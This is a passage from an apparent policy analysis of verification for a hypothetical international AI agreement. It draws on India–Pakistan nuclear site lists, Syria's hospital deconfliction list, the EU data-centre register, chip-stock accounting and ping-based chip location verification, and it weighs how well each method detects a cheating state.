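In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's top military officer during the fighting, gave a different account. He said India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to look for radars around Sargodha. The drone may have hit one of the hills by accident after failing to find any, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026). NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) adds that the drone was running out of fuel and was probably an Israeli-designed Harop. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, accepted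 that the hit was unintended but told IANS that it was "very, very accurate" and that the United States became seriously involved in the crisis only afterward.

If Chauhan is right, the hit probably did not violate the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. But the hit casts doubt on one of the main practical benefits Mehmood claims for the lists. Mehmood presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid. Either Kirana Hills was not on Pakistan's list, or the list did not keep the drone away. Bharti's remark fits the first explanation, though it may have been sarcastic. The hills may also no longer hold anything Pakistan would have to declare.

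The episode also shows that when a state leaves a nuclear site off its list, an attacker can say it didn't know the site was nuclear. Pakistan would run this risk by omitting Kirana Hills, even though Article I protects every nuclear installation, listed or not.

### Would the sites have been safe anyway?

No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan has deliberately attacked a listed site. This is weak evidence that the lists work, because both countries had other reasons not to attack. Each could retaliate against the other's nuclear sites, and both have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998. An attack on a working reactor could also spread radioactive material across a densely populated region, including the attacker's own territory.

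The timing also supports this. The leaders made their promise in 1985, and the governments first exchanged lists in 1992. Neither country attacked the other's nuclear sites in the six years between, when they had only the promise, or in the tense years before 1985.

The absence of any known damage to India's nuclear sites in 2025 is also hard to interpret. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, India's air defenses appear to have largely defeated several waves of Pakistani drones and a few ballistic missiles. Outsiders can't identify every weapon's target.

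Mehmood makes a reasonable case that the agreement has more modest benefits. Before 1988 both countries kept the air defenses around their nuclear sites on high alert, and they seem to have relaxed them since. A commander who wants to strike a nuclear site now presumably needs permission from political leaders, which slows escalation. The yearly exchange also lets the governments signal restraint when they are hardly speaking. But most of these benefits come from the promise not to attack and from the exchange itself, and would remain if the lists were even vaguer.

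Some critics think the lists are dangerous, and one told Mehmood that a government that saw it was losing its chance to strike first could use them to plan a surprise attack. Mehmood replies that the attacker would need complete, detailed lists with information it could not get elsewhere, and the means to destroy every site before the other side could respond. Blurred and incomplete lists don't meet those conditions. The full register in the draft AI treaty would come much closer, especially once inspectors had confirmed that it was complete.

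### The Syrian hospital list

During the Syrian civil war, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, ran a notification system for hospitals, clinics and other aid sites. Aid groups voluntarily sent OCHA the coordinates of their sites, and OCHA passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition so that armed forces would know which places to avoid, a practice called "deconfliction". Taking part brought no new legal protection, since the laws of war already forbid attacks on working hospitals.

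In the spring of 2019, the Syrian government and Russia began an offensive in the northwest, the last large area that the opposition held. The New York Times obtained details of 182 listed sites from aid groups and reported in December that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them (about 15%) since April, all hospitals or clinics. It also found that some coordinates on the list were wrong, and that OCHA had told participants it would not verify them and could not guarantee anyone's safety.

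After ten members of the Security Council demanded an investigation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a Board of Inquiry. It examined only a few attacks, on places that were on the list or had UN support. Guterres published a summary of its findings in April 2020. The Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government "and/or its allies" had attacked three medical facilities, a school and a refuge for children. It thought opposition forces had probably carried out another attack, on a Palestinian refugee camp in Aleppo.

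The Board could not visit the sites because Syria never answered its requests for visas. The Board did not name Russia, say whose aircraft had dropped the bombs, or find that anyone had used the list to choose targets. If Syrian pilots were responsible, it is unclear whether they had seen the list, which OCHA had sent to Russia, their ally.

The New York Times went further in assigning responsibility. In October 2019 it attributed the bombing of four hospitals within twelve hours that May to the Russian air force, using recordings of Russian pilots' radio messages and logs kept by aircraft spotters. Russia denied targeting hospitals and said that some of the coordinates it had received did not match any hospital.

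Many aid workers concluded that the list was useless or harmful. Some doctors in Idlib province announced in 2019 that they would stop sharing their coordinates. Others continued, partly because they assumed the attackers already knew where they were, and partly because listing a hospital created a record that the attackers had been told its location. The UN's humanitarian chief, Mark Lowcock, asked Russia how it was using the information. Russia left the system in June 2020.

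### Did the list help the bombers?

The figure of 27 out of 182 is not enough to establish whether listing raised the danger. That would also require the rate of attacks on similar unlisted hospitals, and the comparison would still be difficult because hospitals near the front had the most reason to join the list and were also the most likely to be bombed.

Many of the locations were probably already known. Physicians for Human Rights, an American group, counted nearly 600 attacks on medical facilities in Syria between 2011 and early 2020, most of them by the government and its allies. Many of these came before the 2019 offensive, and some hospitals had moved into caves or basements because of earlier bombing. The surgical hospital in Kafr Nabl was one of the four bombed in May 2019 that The New York Times later investigated. The Board of Inquiry examined another attack on it that July, when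 the attacker would hardly have needed a list to find it.

The list may still have helped an attacker find hospitals that had moved recently or were well hidden. It could also have helped an attacker who wanted to hit hospitals confirm that a suspicious building was one. The public evidence does not establish how often this happened, but it does show that sharing a site's coordinates does not protect it from an attacker who wants to destroy it and expects no punishment.

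### Which conditions would hold between AI powers

The two cases differ in almost every respect that could explain the outcome, so neither can show which difference mattered most.

| Condition | India and Pakistan | Syrian hospitals | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hand over lists | Yes | No | Yes, under the draft treaty |
| Ban on attack | Specific and unconditional | General laws of war, without enforcement | None in the draft treaty, which allows strikes in some cases |
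| Owner can retaliate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker wants the site destroyed | Perhaps in the 1980s, less since | Apparently | Depends on how the race is going |
| Attack could harm the attacker's own people | Yes, through fallout | No | Not directly |

The United States and China look much more like India and Pakistan than like the Syrian case in terms of reciprocity and retaliation, because each has data centers to lose and could strike the other's. But their stakes may be unequal. If one country has several times as much computing power as the other, it would lose more in an exchange of attacks that destroyed all the computing power on both sides, and the weaker country could end up better off than before. Plan A's data centers in Canada and Mongolia are meant to even out the stakes.

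A smaller country would be in a worse position. Under the draft treaty, State A would give its register to both great powers without receiving theirs, and it might be unable to retaliate against either. An alliance with one of them could provide the threat of retaliation. Without an alliance, State A would depend on neither power wanting to attack, which would put it closer to the position of the hospitals on the Syrian list.

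The comparison with India and Pakistan is weakest on the motive for an attack. India's main reason to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plants was to keep Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and that reason disappeared once Pakistan had them. With AI, the motive could grow over time, because a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would have more reason than ever to destroy the rival's data centers. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep when it mattered most. The 2026 attacks on data centers also show that governments will hit them for much more ordinary reasons.

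An attack on a data center also would not contaminate a region with fallout, although it could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the center. One of the strongest reasons to spare a reactor therefore doesn't apply to a data center.

### A promise not to attack declared sites

Negotiators could add the missing ban to an AI agreement. Each party would promise not to damage any declared data center. This would give State A a reason to declare its small sites, since undeclared ones would have no protection. It would improve on the Indian and Pakistani text, whose ban covers every site, so listing one brings no extra legal benefit.

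The ban would have to cover sabotage and cyberattacks as well as missiles. Mehmood recommends a separate agreement on cyberattacks for India and Pakistan, partly because it is hard to prove who carried one out. Identifying the attacker would be even harder for data centers, where a covert attack may look like an equipment failure. A government can't credibly threaten to retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked.

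Some governments would reject any such ban. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the nuclear agreement to cities and economic targets. Pakistan declined because its conventional forces are weaker and it relies on being able to threaten such targets. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the doctrine that the threat of sabotage keeps rivals from racing to superintelligence. A government that believed in it would object to a ban on attacking data centers because it, too, would rely on being able to threaten them.

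One compromise would be to ban attacks on a state's declared sites only while that state complies with the agreement. The parties would then have to agree on who decides whether a state has stopped complying. If the decision required consensus, as challenge inspections do in the draft treaty, the United States or China could block a finding against itself and keep its protection while cheating. If each party could decide alone, any rival could end a state's protection by declaring it in violation.

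A ban would not make State A's declaration verifiable. If State A declared its forty sites without inspections, as India and Pakistan do, it could leave out the five that hold the 50,000 hidden chips. Those five would lose the ban's protection, but that would matter little to State A, since a state hiding a site already relies on nobody finding it.

Blurred coordinates are more useful to borrow. Suppose State A gave counterparts a circle with a radius of 6 km for each of its twenty-five small sites. Together the circles would cover at most about 2,800 square kilometers, or half a percent of a country the size of France. A counterpart that spotted a data center outside every circle would know at once that it was undeclared. State A could build its hidden sites inside the circles, but the counterpart might then see two data centers where the declaration allowed for one. That check would work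 only if each entry stood for a single building. Inspectors would still need the exact address of each site.

The blurring would do little to stop a rival state with satellites, which would only have to search half a percent of the country for buildings with unusually large cooling systems. It would offer more protection if the list leaked to a terrorist group, which might not be able to identify an unmarked building in a circle covering part of a city. A sabotage team could use whatever locations its sponsor had found.

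## National totals without addresses: the European data-center register

A state could go further than blurring coordinates by declaring its total number of chips without naming any sites. The European Union already handles data-center information in roughly this way. Operators report on each site to an EU database, but the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. The EU created the scheme to measure energy and water use, not for arms control, but it has tried out the format in 27 countries.

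### What operators report and who sees it

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which supplements the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (EED), sets the reporting rules. They cover any data center whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kW, a twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

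Each operator reports the site's name, owner, municipality, floor area and installed power, and the energy and water it used in the previous year. Operators don't have to give a street address, but an operator's name and a municipality would usually be enough to find the building. They also don't report the number of AI chips. The nearest substitute is a measure of server performance based on a benchmark for ordinary processors.

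They also report how much backup power and cooling equipment each site has. A saboteur might value this more than anything else in the database, because it indicates how much equipment would have to fail before the computers did.

The Commission can see every entry, and each national government can see those for its own territory. The public gets the number of reporting data centers in each country, how many fall into each size band, their combined power, energy and water use, and some averages. The top band covers all data centers above 10 MW.

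Even the Commission's consultants saw only part of the database. For the 2025 study *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, EY and the Borderstep Institute had to sign a confidentiality declaration before receiving anonymized entries that gave each site's country but not its municipality.

The directive also requires operators to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets, but few do. In the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, 44 of 186 large data centers had published their electricity use by late 2025, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026).

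### The dispute over secrecy

Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. The stated reason is the commercial interest of owners and operators, not the risk of attack.

The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, promised only to publish the data in aggregated form, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). A few weeks later, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article, which would make every site's information confidential and block freedom-of-information requests. The Commission adopted it almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* found similar copying in the regulation's preamble.

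Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, said officials should decide case by case which figures to protect. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to drop the clause.

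Reporters from the Dutch nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners tried to get the site figures by filing information requests in all 27 EU member states for *Data Centre Silence* (2026). In September, Lighthouse Reports complained to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention. The committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

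People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the figures were also kept secret because operators might stop reporting if the public could see them, even though the law requires reports. Chip owners would make the same argument to negotiators of an AI agreement. The European experience supports it only weakly, because most operators didn't report even when promised secrecy, although fewer might have reported without that promise. Some operators evidently didn't trust the promise. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reports.

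### How much is missing

About 770 data centers, or 36% of those the rules cover, had reported when Schmidt and Joyner wrote in April 2026. The Commission considered only 80% of the data these centers sent accurate and reliable.

Some countries have higher reporting rates. The *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* found that 335 of Germany's 529 data centers had reported, but the 529 came from a commercial directory because the analysts had no official list to compare the reports with. For the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025) found three outside counts, of 184, 194 and 289 data centers. The choice of directory can therefore change a country's calculated reporting rate considerably.

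A count of missing reports can also understate how much of the total is missing. In the Dutch data, 27% of the data centers that reported gave no energy use, but those centers had 48% of the reported floor space.

Electricity meter data provide a rough check on the EU's published total for data centers, which was 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025, according to Stanciuc. Irish data centers alone used 7.7 TWh that year, according to figures from Ireland's statistics office reported in Data Centre Review's *Data centres consumed 23% of Ireland’s electricity in 2025* (2026). If both figures were right, Ireland would account for 37% of the electricity used by data centers in the EU. That share is hard to believe, even for a major hub, and it is more likely that the EU total leaves out a great deal.

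The same total rose by 26% in a year. Some of the increase must come from new data centers, but some may come from older ones reporting for the first time, and the total doesn't separate the two. A counterpart watching State A's national total would have the same difficulty, because an increase might come from chips that State A had just bought or from chips it had owned for years and failed to declare.

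A treaty with inspectors and penalties should get better reporting than an energy-efficiency rule. The EU may add partial auditing after a review due by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Still, a government can't declare chips it doesn't know about. If State A's companies reported as poorly as Europe's do, State A could declare a badly wrong total even while trying to comply.

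### A label for every site

The EU is moving toward naming individual sites. On September 21, 2026, the Commission published rules for a public label that would grade each data center from A to G on how efficiently it uses energy and water. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the first labels are expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

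In a March draft, the European Commission (2026) proposed putting each data center's name, operator and location on its label. The label's grades are ratios, such as the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that these ratios hide how much power and water a site consumes.

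A defense planner in State A would dislike the March version for a different reason, because it would reveal a site's location but not its size. The labels would mainly help a terrorist group, which could use them to find small sites it had never heard of.

The labels would be much better than national totals for checking completeness. Anyone who knew of a data center without a label could report it, whereas nobody can tell whether a particular building is included in a total. However, data centers that support defense and civil protection are exempt, so the lack of a label could identify a large site as one of them.

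### Counting chips in and out

A national total of AI chips can be checked against the flow of chips into and out of a country. Counting from the first chip the country ever had,

chips held = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips retired.

Other parties keep records of most of these flows. Manufacturers record how many chips they made, and sellers abroad record how many they shipped. Retirements are the exception, because the owner may be the only one who knows whether a chip was really scrapped.

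Outsiders can already do part of this accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and several million chips had no known owner.

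At the same rate, about 400,000 of State A's chips would be untraced, eight times the number in the violation. Governments with access to manufacturers' customer records should be able to trace a much larger share, and Plan A's supporters expect them to trace 98.5%.

Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't establish which country it is in. A large cloud company has data centers in many countries and can move chips between them without selling any. An agreement would have to say whether State A declares the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, or both. Sales records are better suited to a declaration based on ownership, but inspectors need one based on territory.

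Small errors in each part of the calculation add up. Suppose State A's accounts look like this:

| | Chips | Inspectorate's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 2,000,000 | ±40,000 |
| Exported | 100,000 | ±10,000 |
| Retired | 150,000 | ±30,000 |
| Held | 1,750,000 | ±51,000 |

The last figure assumes that the three errors are independent:

√(40,000² + 10,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 51,000.

That is close to 3% of the total. With a margin of 3%, or 52,500 chips, the inspectorate could not tell State A's 50,000 hidden chips from ordinary error.

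The errors also might not be independent, since State A would know which entry was hardest to check. It could scrap 100,000 chips and report scrapping 150,000. The draft treaty would prevent this by having inspectors oversee the destruction.

Accounting works better for countries with fewer chips. A country with 100,000 chips and the same 3% margin could hide only about 3,000. If State A's stock grew tenfold, its margin would grow to 525,000 chips, as many as two and a half of its largest sites hold. Totals therefore give the least assurance about the countries with the most chips, which are the ones that worry their rivals most.

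### When exporters and importers disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses national totals. It restricts many chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses. Each year, its members tell the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), how much of these chemicals they imported from and exported to each country. The OPCW can then compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports. Experience suggests that these figures rarely match exactly.

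The two countries' figures often differ, even when neither is hiding anything. One country may count a weak mixture that the other leaves out. A shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, or pass through a third country that only one side records. Customs categories don't exactly match the convention's list of chemicals. In 2008 the members agreed on common guidelines for counting trade, but mismatches have continued.

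A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but by itself it is weak evidence of cheating. Besides the totals, governments must declare to the OPCW any plants that handle more than certain amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them.

AI chips should be easier to reconcile than chemicals because they are not diluted and come in whole units with serial numbers, from very few manufacturers. Some of the same problems would remain, though. A chip may go from a factory in one country to a server assembler in another before it reaches its buyer, and customs officers may record the server but not the chips inside.

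Timing alone could produce a gap as large as the violation. If State A imported 600,000 chips a year, or 50,000 a month, exporters might count one month's deliveries in December and State A might count them in January. A gap caused by timing does not keep growing, and the delayed chips appear in the next year's imports. Chips that State A never declares stay missing, so the inspectorate would learn more by following the same chips over two or three years than by examining a single year's difference.

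### Nothing to visit

Even a perfectly balanced account is only paperwork, and a total gives inspectors no way to test it on the ground.

Suppose State A hid its 50,000 extra chips inside five of its declared sites, with 10,000 more at each than it admitted. Inspectors with a list could visit ten of the forty sites, chosen at random. The chance that they would miss all five is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) × (26/36) ≈ 22%,

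so they would have a 78% chance of catching the violation after visiting a quarter of the sites. Inspectors with only a total would have no list to draw from. They could ask to see a few data centers, but State A would choose which ones.

The total would be no more useful if State A put the chips in five undeclared buildings. If a counterpart spotted one by satellite and inspectors counted 10,000 chips there, State A could reply that those chips were always part of its 1.75 million. To disprove this from counts alone, the inspectors would also have to find and count the chips at all forty sites that State A did include, and show that the combined count was 1.76 million.

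A national total can still expose very large violations through the accounts, and it commits State A to a number that defectors or leaked records might later contradict. Arms-control treaties that publish totals usually support them with firmer evidence. The published totals under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, came from detailed lists that the two governments exchanged privately.

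### How a total gives sites away

A terrorist group or a sabotage team cannot use a national total to find a target. The total could be more helpful to a rival that wants to destroy all of State A's capacity, because the rival could estimate from it how much capacity it has yet to find.

Suppose the rival has found State A's fifteen larger sites and estimates that they hold 1.5 million chips. Subtracting this from the declared 1.75 million leaves about 250,000 chips elsewhere. If the rival's estimate for each site is as accurate as Epoch AI's, and the errors are independent, its estimate for all fifteen would be within about 160,000 chips of the true number 80% of the time. The rival would therefore learn that it had probably missed some sites, but not whether it had missed ten or forty.

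The EU's format would give the rival much of the remaining information. It lists the number of sites in each size band, so State A would disclose that it had fifteen data centers above 10 MW and twenty-five at or just below that size. The rival would then know how many targets it still had to find. If inspectors had confirmed the numbers, the rival would have most of the assurance it wants that its target list is complete, even though no addresses were published.

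Comparing successive reports can reveal the size of a single site. If State A declares forty sites and 1.75 million chips one year, and forty-one sites and 1.95 million chips the next, the new site has 200,000 chips if nothing else changed. Local news about a large campus that opened that year would then reveal where those chips are.

The other weakness is that totals for small groups can reveal a single site's figures. A total that covers one site is that site's figure, and when it covers two, either owner can subtract its own share to get the other's. Under the European Commission's regulation, the Commission can publish averages by type or size of data center only if the category contains at least three, but this minimum doesn't apply to national totals. As the regulation is written, if only one data center in a country reports, its exact power, energy and water use would be published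 as the national figures.

A minimum of three sites per group isn't always enough, either. If one site has 200,000 chips and the other two have 10,000 each, the total of 220,000 is a good estimate of the largest site's count.

### Protecting sites, and the price in accuracy

Statistics offices have long had the same problem with business surveys, where a total for a small town might reveal one factory's sales. Their usual remedies would also work for chips, but each makes the data somewhat less accurate or less detailed.

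| Remedy | What State A would do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Publish a figure only if it covers at least three sites and none of them dominates | In a table by region and size, the figures for 86% of capacity would disappear, because each region has only one site in the largest class and two in the middle one |
| Extra suppression | Withhold a second figure whenever someone could recover the first by subtraction | To hide the total for its five largest sites, State A would also have to withhold the total for another size class |
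| Rounding | Round the national total to the nearest 100,000 | The declared 1.75 million and the actual 1.8 million would both appear as 1.8 million |
| Less frequent reports | Report every two years, so that several new sites share each increase | Counterparts could wait up to two years for a figure to check |
| Random noise | Add or subtract a random number of chips | The error depends on how large a site the noise has to hide |

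Statisticians can set the amount of noise precisely with a method called differential privacy. It limits how much the presence of any one site can change the probability of a given published result. A common version draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is

b = Δ / ε.

Here Δ is the largest number of chips that one site could add to the total, and ε sets how strict the protection is. At ε = 1, including or leaving out a site changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b.

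To hide a site with 200,000 chips at that setting, State A would need noise with a standard deviation of about 283,000, or 16% of its total, which would also hide the violation. To hide a site with 10,000 chips, it would need a standard deviation of about 14,000, less than 1% of the total. The weaker setting suits State A better, since secrecy mainly protects its small sites. This smaller noise would usually leave a gap of 50,000 visible, although the 3% error in the chip accounts could still hide it.

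Repeated publication weakens the protection. If State A's stock stayed the same and the state added fresh noise to each report, anyone could closely estimate the true number by averaging the reports.

All of these remedies assume that readers trust whoever prepares the figures, and a counterpart has no reason to trust State A. If State A added the noise itself, it could blame the noise for any missing chips. The inspectorate could instead receive the exact total and add the noise, or State A could prove cryptographically that the published figure came from an exact total it had already committed to but kept secret, though neither method would show that the exact total was true.

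## Locating chips to a region by signal delay

A state could declare how many chips it has in each region, instead of a national total or a list of addresses. The inspectorate would then need to confirm that the chips are in the declared region without learning which buildings hold them. Researchers have worked on a very similar problem to catch smugglers who take American AI chips to China. Their favored method times a signal's trip to the chip and back. It can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is too imprecise to aim a missile but may be enough to tell one region from another.

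### How a ping limits distance

The method, ping-based location verification, relies on landmark servers, which are computers at confirmed locations. A server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside the chip, and sends it back. If no one else has the key, the signature proves which chip answered. The chip can't have prepared its answer in advance, because each challenge is new.

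The server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber, or 200 km in a millisecond (ms). Since the signal has to go out and come back, a reply that takes t milliseconds limits the chip's distance to

d ≤ 100 × t km.

A round trip of 1 ms means the chip is at most 100 km from the server, and one of 5 ms means it is at most 500 km away. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them all overlap.

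Most replies take longer than the physical minimum, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes correcting for this by having the servers ping one another. Comparing the ping times with the known distances between servers shows how far a signal usually travels in a given time, and the system sets its distance limit so that about 95% of these measurements fall within it. Each server would then ping the chip about 20 times and keep the shortest result, since heavy traffic can only slow a signal. Investigators would act only if suspicious readings continued for hours or days.

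A chip's owner can easily delay its replies to make it look as if it might be farther away, but making it look nearer is much harder. Suppose State A, the invented country with 40 data centers in five regions, moves a chip out of Region 1 and leaves an ordinary computer there to forward the challenges. The computer has to fetch each signature from the chip's new location, and the extra trip adds a detectable delay. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that slowing every reply could widen the chip's possible area to the whole globe, which would itself suggest tampering. An agreement would have to count a slow or missing reply as a failed test, or State A could keep every location vague by delaying all its replies.

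A faster link weakens the test. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a 1 ms round trip by radio could reach a chip 150 km away. The inspectorate could allow for this by using the higher speed in its calculations, but each circle would then cover 2.25 times the area.

Dark fiber, a private cable without other users' traffic, can make a chip seem closer than it is. Its signals are still bound by the physical speed limit, but they can avoid the ordinary delays that the distance estimate assumes. If replies that take 5 ms normally come from within 250 km, a chip on a straight private cable could reply just as quickly from almost 500 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that such links take a lot of money and skill and might be detected. That is more reassuring about smugglers than about State A, which can lay cables on its own territory.

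### Accuracy and cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with the same title as the seven-step proposal, puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is precise to between about 3 and 100 meters, but its signals often fail to reach chips inside a data center, and someone can fake them with equipment costing around $200.

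The best results are near the lower end of that range. A 2022 experiment in Europe used 80 landmark servers and had a median error below 100 km, and a 2024 experiment in the United States reached similar precision with 450. Neither experiment tested AI chips, and with a median error below 100 km, almost half the estimates could still be off by more than 100 km.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared pings with alternatives including physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, inventory software and GPS. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than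 10 million scenarios, and that inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

CSET nevertheless concludes that pings have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have paid too little attention to, and that they are useful for producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It therefore recommends pairing them with physical inspections, so that inspectors can check when a chip appears to be in the wrong place. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would have to visit sites anyway to count chips, so the cost comparison matters less. Pings would mainly help them decide where to go and show whether chips had moved between visits.

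Cost is a minor obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later, higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even $12.5 million is under 0.1% of the total value of State A's chips, valued at about $10,000 per H100-equivalent.

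### Decoys and stolen keys

A cheater who extracted a chip's key could defeat the timing test by giving a copy to a decoy in Region 1, which would answer every challenge quickly while the real chip worked somewhere else. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and that extracting it takes highly specialized tools. But a government is much more likely than a smuggler to have those tools, such as the ion beams and laser microscopes that laboratories use to study circuits. Nvidia also did not design its security system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

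A state whose own companies make AI chips might not need to extract the chips' keys, because a manufacturer under government pressure could keep a copy of each key or put the same key in two chips. The state's counterparts would therefore have to watch the factory install the keys, or identify chips in some other way.

Physical inspection can catch decoys without a list of addresses. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask State A to take them to those chips. Suppose State A had moved 50,000 of its 1.75 million declared chips to secret sites and left decoys to answer for them. If inspectors asked to see 100 chips, the chance that at least one would be missing is

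1 − (1 − 50,000/1,750,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%.

But such a sample would also take inspectors to about 11 of the 25 small sites on average, so a few rounds of inspection would reveal most of the addresses that the regional format was meant to protect.

### Fingerprinting the chip itself

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their test makes many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the results over many rounds form a fingerprint. The fingerprint also depends on a number called a seed, which changes the race. The manufacturer would record a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the landmark server would later use a different one of these seeds for each challenge so that the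 owner couldn't replay an old answer.

A test of this method ran each of two seeds ten times on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

This result is promising, but the test was very small. In State A, an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 21,000 mistaken readings each time the inspectorate checked every chip. Tee and Happel also have not shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another building, and they have not ruled out that a cheater could simulate the chip.

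Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract before it can work out the distance. If State A found a way to run the test 1% faster, it would gain 29 ms, enough to move a chip 2,900 km farther away without changing the total response time. A practical version would need a much shorter test, or would have to use fingerprints to confirm a chip's identity and a separate ping to measure its distance. The separate ping would bring back the problem of proving that the same chip had answered both.

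Recording the fingerprints also takes time. Monthly challenges for five years would need 60 seeds per chip. With eight recorded runs for each seed, as in the experiment, the factory would need about 23 minutes per chip. Chips already in use have no factory record, so inspectors would have to visit them once to record their fingerprints.

### The Chip Security Act and China's objection

In the United States, the Chip Security Act could make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Either pings or periodic inspections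 could satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the full text could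 appear within days.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has built an optional tool that uses the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip is in, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which cites Reuters.

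China's reaction suggests that the method could be hard to include in an agreement. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer reported that the tracking bill seemed to have added to their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Pings require neither, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* reports that the bill states it does not require a kill switch. But a government can object to letting a rival's servers contact its most valuable computers. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that the method would open a new network path into the most protected part of the chip, giving hackers a way to attack the data there.

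A reciprocal agreement would answer part of China's objection, since American chips would have to respond to the same pings. The Chip Security Act would not require this, because it covers only chips in foreign countries. It also would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for use at home, which would need their own compatible system.

### What regional figures reveal in State A

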